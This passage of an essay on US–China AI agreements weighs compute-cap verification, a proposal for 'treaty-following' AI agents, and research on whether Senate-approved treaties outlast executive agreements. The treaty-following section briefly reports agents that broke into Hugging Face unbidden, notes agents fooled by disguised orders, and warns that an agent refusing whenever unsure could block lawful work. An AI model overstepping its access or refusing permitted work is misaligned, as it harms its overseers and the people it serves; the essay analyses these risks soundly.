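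A discovery of this kind would also weaken the cap on computation, because a cheating government could then train a more capable model while staying under the limit. The two governments might be able to verify that neither was doing very large training runs, but not that neither was getting closer to superintelligence. A treaty presented as a guarantee against progress toward superintelligence would therefore give false confidence. A treaty that limited only large training runs would be more modest, but each side could check most of it.

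### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers would design an agent to obey its government's instructions unless an instruction would breach a particular treaty. Two governments could then agree to use only such agents for certain work.

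Suppose an AI agent built to follow a treaty plans shipments for a Chinese or American ministry, and an official tells it to move 500 AI chips to an undeclared site. The agent would check the order against the treaty, find that every large cluster must be registered, and refuse. In principle, the other government would need fewer inspectors because it could rely on how the agent was built. This approach seems best suited to clear prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking named power grids or hospitals.

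The proposal covers only agents that states use. Private companies do most of the advanced training, so treaty-following agents would do little to enforce the cap in the Texas or Guizhou example unless governments required companies to use them too. An official could also get around the agent by giving the order to a person or an unrestricted agent.

Verification would remain a problem. The other government would need to know that the agent in use was the one it had examined, and that nobody had retrained it since. Its experts would need access to the model and the computers running it, which governments and companies are especially reluctant to give. Current training methods also do not reliably produce models that obey their developers' rules. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been told to do so. A treaty would be harder to follow than most rules, because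 an agent would have to resist a user who disguised the purpose of an order. If the official in the example had split the shipment into small lots and called them spare parts, the agent might have approved every one.

Even an honest agent would have to interpret the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, states must read a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. Lawyers applying this rule often disagree. An American agent working from the English text and a Chinese agent working from the Chinese one could reach different conclusions about the same shipment, and each government could prefer its own agent's conclusion. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could write special rules of interpretation or set up a tribunal. A tribunal might take months over a question that the agent has to answer in seconds, so the governments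 would also need a rule for what the agent does in the meantime. If it refused whenever it was unsure, it might block lawful work, and officials would be tempted to stop using it.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that an AI agent's acts should count legally as acts of the state that uses it. Otherwise, a government whose agent broke the treaty could blame a software fault and deny responsibility. The rule would let the other government respond as it would to any other breach, though it would first have to discover the breach.

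## Whether legislative approval makes agreements last longer

The different outcomes of New START and the Incidents at Sea Agreement cannot show whether legislative approval makes agreements last longer. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) addresses this question by comparing Article II treaties with executive agreements across the American record as a whole.

### Nyarko's comparison

The data cover agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012 and that appear in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of binding agreements. Nyarko counted an agreement as having ended if it was on the list one year and missing the next.

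He then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. A simple average would mislead because many of the agreements were still in force when the data stopped, so their full lifespans were unknown. Survival analysis includes these agreements for as long as they were observed. For each year of age, it compares the number of agreements that ended with the number still in force. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives the chance of lasting many years. For example, if 3 per cent of executive agreements and 1 per cent of treaties ended each year (invented figures), about 54 per cent of the executive agreements (0.97²⁰) and 82 per cent of the treaties (0.99²⁰) would still be in force after 20 years.

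Nyarko found that treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements. The result held when he controlled for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and whether the president's opponents held power in Congress. Controlling for subject means, roughly, comparing a tax treaty with an executive agreement on tax rather than one on fishing. A blog post from Cambridge University Press, also titled *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, likened the Article II treaty to a "pinky promise" and warned that the United States would lose a way to show how serious a promise is if it abandoned the treaty.

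An earlier draft of the article attributed the difference to the political burden of going through the Senate. The published version is more careful about causes, as Swaine acknowledges in *Samsons or Methuselahs* (2019), an otherwise critical response.

Nyarko was mainly comparing one kind of legislative approval with another, because most executive agreements also rest on an act of Congress. His result therefore does not show whether legislative approval makes agreements last longer. He also could not compare treaties with memoranda, since *Treaties in Force* leaves out non-binding instruments, so his numbers are of little help to a government choosing between a memorandum on AI and any binding agreement.

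### What it means to drop off the list

*Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, but Swaine points out that the partner may have withdrawn instead, the two may have agreed to end it, or a new agreement may have replaced it. Only an American withdrawal is much evidence of whether the United States keeps its promises. This method would count the nuclear agreement with China as having ended in 2015, although a new agreement with stricter terms replaced it.

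The opposite error also occurs, because an agreement can stay on the list long after it has stopped mattering. Swaine calls these "zombie pacts". New START's last three years, after Russia suspended it, would count fully toward its duration. A treaty also stays in force even if Congress never passes the law needed to carry it out.

Nyarko reasonably defends counting agreements that simply expired. Negotiators who doubt a partner may insist on an early end date, so a short term can be a sign of unreliability. But he cannot tell how often this happens, or which side was doubted.

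### The signalling argument

Lisa Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, offers a reason why treaties might be more reliable. Suppose a president would benefit from an agreement for years if he kept it, but only briefly if he planned to break it. Winning over two thirds of the Senate takes time and usually concessions. A president who intends to comply can expect the agreement's benefits to outweigh the time and concessions, but one who plans to cheat probably cannot. A foreign government can therefore infer that a president who seeks the Senate's approval is likely to comply. Martin's model predicts that presidents will use treaties for the agreements with the highest benefits, and she tested it on American agreements from 1980 to 1999.

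For the signal to work, the other government has to care which route the president takes. Swaine examines three cases that scholars often cite as proof that foreign governments do, and finds them weak:

- For the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms, the US Senate forced the change from the executive agreement used for SALT I. The Soviet Union had objected only to putting some commitments in a separate short-term protocol.
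- In the talks on the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, Russia wanted binding commitments instead of parallel pledges. American senators were the ones who insisted on the treaty form.
- The Philippines did argue that both countries' senates should approve a new agreement on American military bases. The United States resisted sending it to its own Senate, and the Philippine Senate blocked the agreement anyway.

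Swaine also doubts that the other government usually knows, when it commits itself, which route the president will choose. The theory seems most plausible for a major agreement between two rivals that follow each other's politics closely, such as an AI agreement between the United States and China.

But seeking legislative approval signals only the intentions of the president who seeks it. Russia could infer a good deal about Barack Obama's intentions from the months he spent winning votes for New START, but almost nothing about those of the president in office when it expired. AI agreements would have the same problem, since an American president can serve only two terms and may negotiate the agreement late in the second.

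### Hathaway's case for both houses

Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, disagrees with Nyarko and argues that nearly all Article II treaties should instead be executive agreements that both houses of Congress approve by ordinary majority. She thinks such agreements are more democratic, because the House of Representatives takes part, and easier to conclude. When she wrote, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had been waiting in the Senate since 1994, while a trade agreement with Peru signed in 2006 had passed both houses by the end of 2007.

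She also claims that these agreements are more reliable, and gives two reasons in *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008), a reply to critics on the law blog Opinio Juris. The first is enforcement. When Congress approves an executive agreement by statute, it can put the necessary domestic rules in the same act, whereas a treaty often has to wait for a separate implementing law.

The second is withdrawal. If a president withdraws from a treaty, it loses any direct effect it had in American courts. If he withdraws from an agreement that Congress approved by statute, he may end the international obligation, but he cannot repeal the statute. Hathaway gives the example of a statute that bars the government from raising tariffs back to their old level, even after the trade agreement ends, unless Congress passes another law. A president might accept such limits because they would also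 bind his successor.

Two critics replying in Opinio Juris' *Reflections on Treaties' End* (2008) liked much of the proposal but doubted its claim about reliability. According to Hathaway, they thought the two forms were about equally durable. They seem largely right about this, because the protection comes from the statute. If Congress passed a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency, that duty would survive a president's exit from the agreement, whether the law had approved an executive agreement or implemented an Article II treaty. The foreign partner would lose its right to the reports, but a later president could resume cooperation without rebuilding the reporting system. Hathaway's route does, however, remove the risk that the Senate consents to a treaty and Congress then fails to pass the law implementing it.

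Nyarko's results do not refute her. She regards an executive agreement as a proper substitute for a treaty only if Congress approves the negotiated text. Such agreements are rare. The executive agreements in Nyarko's data rest overwhelmingly on powers that Congress granted in advance, sometimes decades earlier, so their shorter average life is weak evidence of how long an agreement that Congress had debated and passed would last. Swaine adds that a president's freedom to leave treaties could make a treaty less reliable in a particular case, even if treaties last longer on average.

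### Agreements that would have lasted anyway

The harder problem with Nyarko's comparison is selection, because agreements don't go to the Senate at random. Presidents may choose the treaty form when they are confident of support, and senators may insist on it when the stakes are high, so both may be picking agreements that would last in any form.

Suppose the United States makes 1,000 agreements, and their legal form has no effect on how long they last. Some are settled arrangements, such as an extradition agreement with an ally, and 90 per cent of these are still in force after 20 years. The rest are provisional, and 40 per cent of them last that long. The government uses the treaty form mostly for the settled ones.

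| | Settled | Provisional | In force after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Article II treaties | 80 | 20 | 80 (80 per cent) |
| 900 executive agreements | 180 | 720 | 450 (50 per cent) |

The two forms survive at the same rate among settled agreements, and also among provisional ones. The gap of 30 percentage points in the last column appears only when the two groups are combined, but a researcher who saw only that column might credit the Senate with it. Controls help only as far as they capture what the parties expected. Subject and partner capture some of this, but the parties' expectations can be very different for two agreements with the same country on the same subject.

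The Senate also filters out weak agreements, because treaties that senators reject or never vote on do not come into force and so are not in the data. Negotiators, however, have to account for the risk of such a failure. Even if the treaty form caused the whole gap in the table, an executive agreement that was certain to take effect would have a 50 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 80 per cent for a treaty that came into force. The treaty route would therefore be the better choice only if the chance of Senate consent were above 62.5 per cent (50 ÷ 80), and few people would put it that high for a binding AI agreement with China.

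Nyarko warns against reading his results as proof of causation, but they still make it harder to claim that the treaty form is obsolete. The evidence that treaties last longer is much stronger than the evidence that the Senate's vote is the reason.

### Fixed terms, renewal and ways out

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, thinks Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. For instance, the United States supplied surplus farm goods to developing countries under a series of executive agreements. It made four with Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s, changing the goods and quantities each time. Similar agreements make up a noticeable part of Nyarko's data. Each would count there as a failure when it ended, while Koremenos would count the whole series as one successful relationship.

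A fixed term can also make agreement possible. In 1962 coffee-exporting countries negotiated export quotas to support the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They settled on an agreement that would expire and be renegotiated. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent under the 1983 agreement. The United States, which joined as an importer to keep Latin American economies stable during the Cold War, would probably have refused a permanent commitment.

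Koremenos tested the broader idea on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004. One group of coders judged the problem each agreement dealt with, and a separate group recorded its design. In 60 per cent of the agreements, the parties faced high uncertainty about how cooperation would turn out, and these agreements were more likely to have fixed terms. Among the 76 agreements that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties both to involve such uncertainty and to have an end date. Executive agreements may therefore end sooner because negotiators chose to give them end dates.

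This is a serious objection to Nyarko, but it does not prove that fixed terms make cooperation last longer. The statistics show when negotiators choose an end date. Koremenos relies on theory and on cases like coffee for the claim that the end date helps.

Arms control is a less encouraging example. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the START treaty of 1991 as perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty limiting AI development. START had a term of 15 years, and the United States and Russia followed it with two more treaties, the second being New START. This pattern resembled the coffee agreements for more than three decades, until the two governments reached an end date without a replacement. An agreement that needs renewal ends if either government does nothing, whereas an open-ended one continues until one of them gives notice, so a government that wants to leave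 has to say so openly.

Permanent agreements can also end. Scher and colleagues point to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which had no end date but was replaced by the World Trade Organization in the 1990s. The new agreement incorporated the earlier rules.

Another option is an escape clause, which lets a party suspend a duty for a time without leaving the agreement. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001, using a formal model of trade agreements, that such clauses make cooperation more durable if using them imposes some burden. If there is no burden, governments will use the clause constantly, and if the burden is too heavy, a government under pressure will abandon the agreement instead. The emergency article in the US–EU aviation agreement works somewhat like this, because a regulator that uses it has to inform the other side. An AI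 agreement could let a government delay an incident report that would expose an intelligence source, provided it told its partner that it was withholding a report.

Koremenos also lists monitoring, dispute settlement and punishment as signs of a serious commitment. Monitoring matters even without formal penalties, because a party that sees a breach can respond in kind. A joint body that regularly exchanges records could do some of the monitoring. Koremenos does not estimate how many years such provisions add to an agreement's life, and they occur in both treaties and executive agreements.

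An agreement can also last a long time because it requires very little. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements, though temporary, required the United States to change its behavior more than the UN convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date, did. A US–China treaty to "exchange views" on AI could likewise last fifty years because it would require little of either government.

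### China, other states and AI

The American findings are hard to apply to other countries because few of them offer a similar choice of approval procedures. Hathaway compared lawmaking procedures in nearly every country and found almost no parallel to the US Senate's two-thirds vote. Most governments approve international commitments the same way they approve domestic laws. Researchers therefore cannot repeat Nyarko's comparison in most countries, and his data cover only US agreements.

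The signalling argument also depends on a vote that the leader might lose. In China the Communist Party controls the NPC Standing Committee, so winning its approval is unlikely to be difficult for the leadership or to show whether the leadership means to comply. A British government with a secure majority faces only a slightly greater risk of losing in Parliament. American negotiators would learn more from Chinese actions that are hard to fake or reverse than from a unanimous vote. China could, for example, give its regulator a budget and legal duties under the agreement, or let inspectors install equipment at a data centre.

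Koremenos's findings should generalize better, since her sample covers the whole world and most of it does not involve the United States. It has no agreements on AI, but AI clearly meets her description of high uncertainty, because neither government knows what the next models will be able to do or which country will be ahead when they arrive. This uncertainty favours a fixed term with a planned renegotiation. A fixed term weakens the case for seeking Senate approval, because each new term might need another two-thirds vote, and Koremenos suggests that executive agreements suit temporary arrangements if they are easier to replace.

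However, no sensible term is short enough to keep up with the technology. The coffee agreements ran for several years at a time, while AI developers release new models every few months. Renegotiation could deal with slower changes, such as one country overtaking the other or a new government coming to power. Definitions of an incident and lists of tests would need to go in annexes like those of the US–EU aviation agreement. The American record from 1982 to 2012 has no close equivalent to a technology that changes this fast, so any forecast of how long such an agreement would last is partly a guess.
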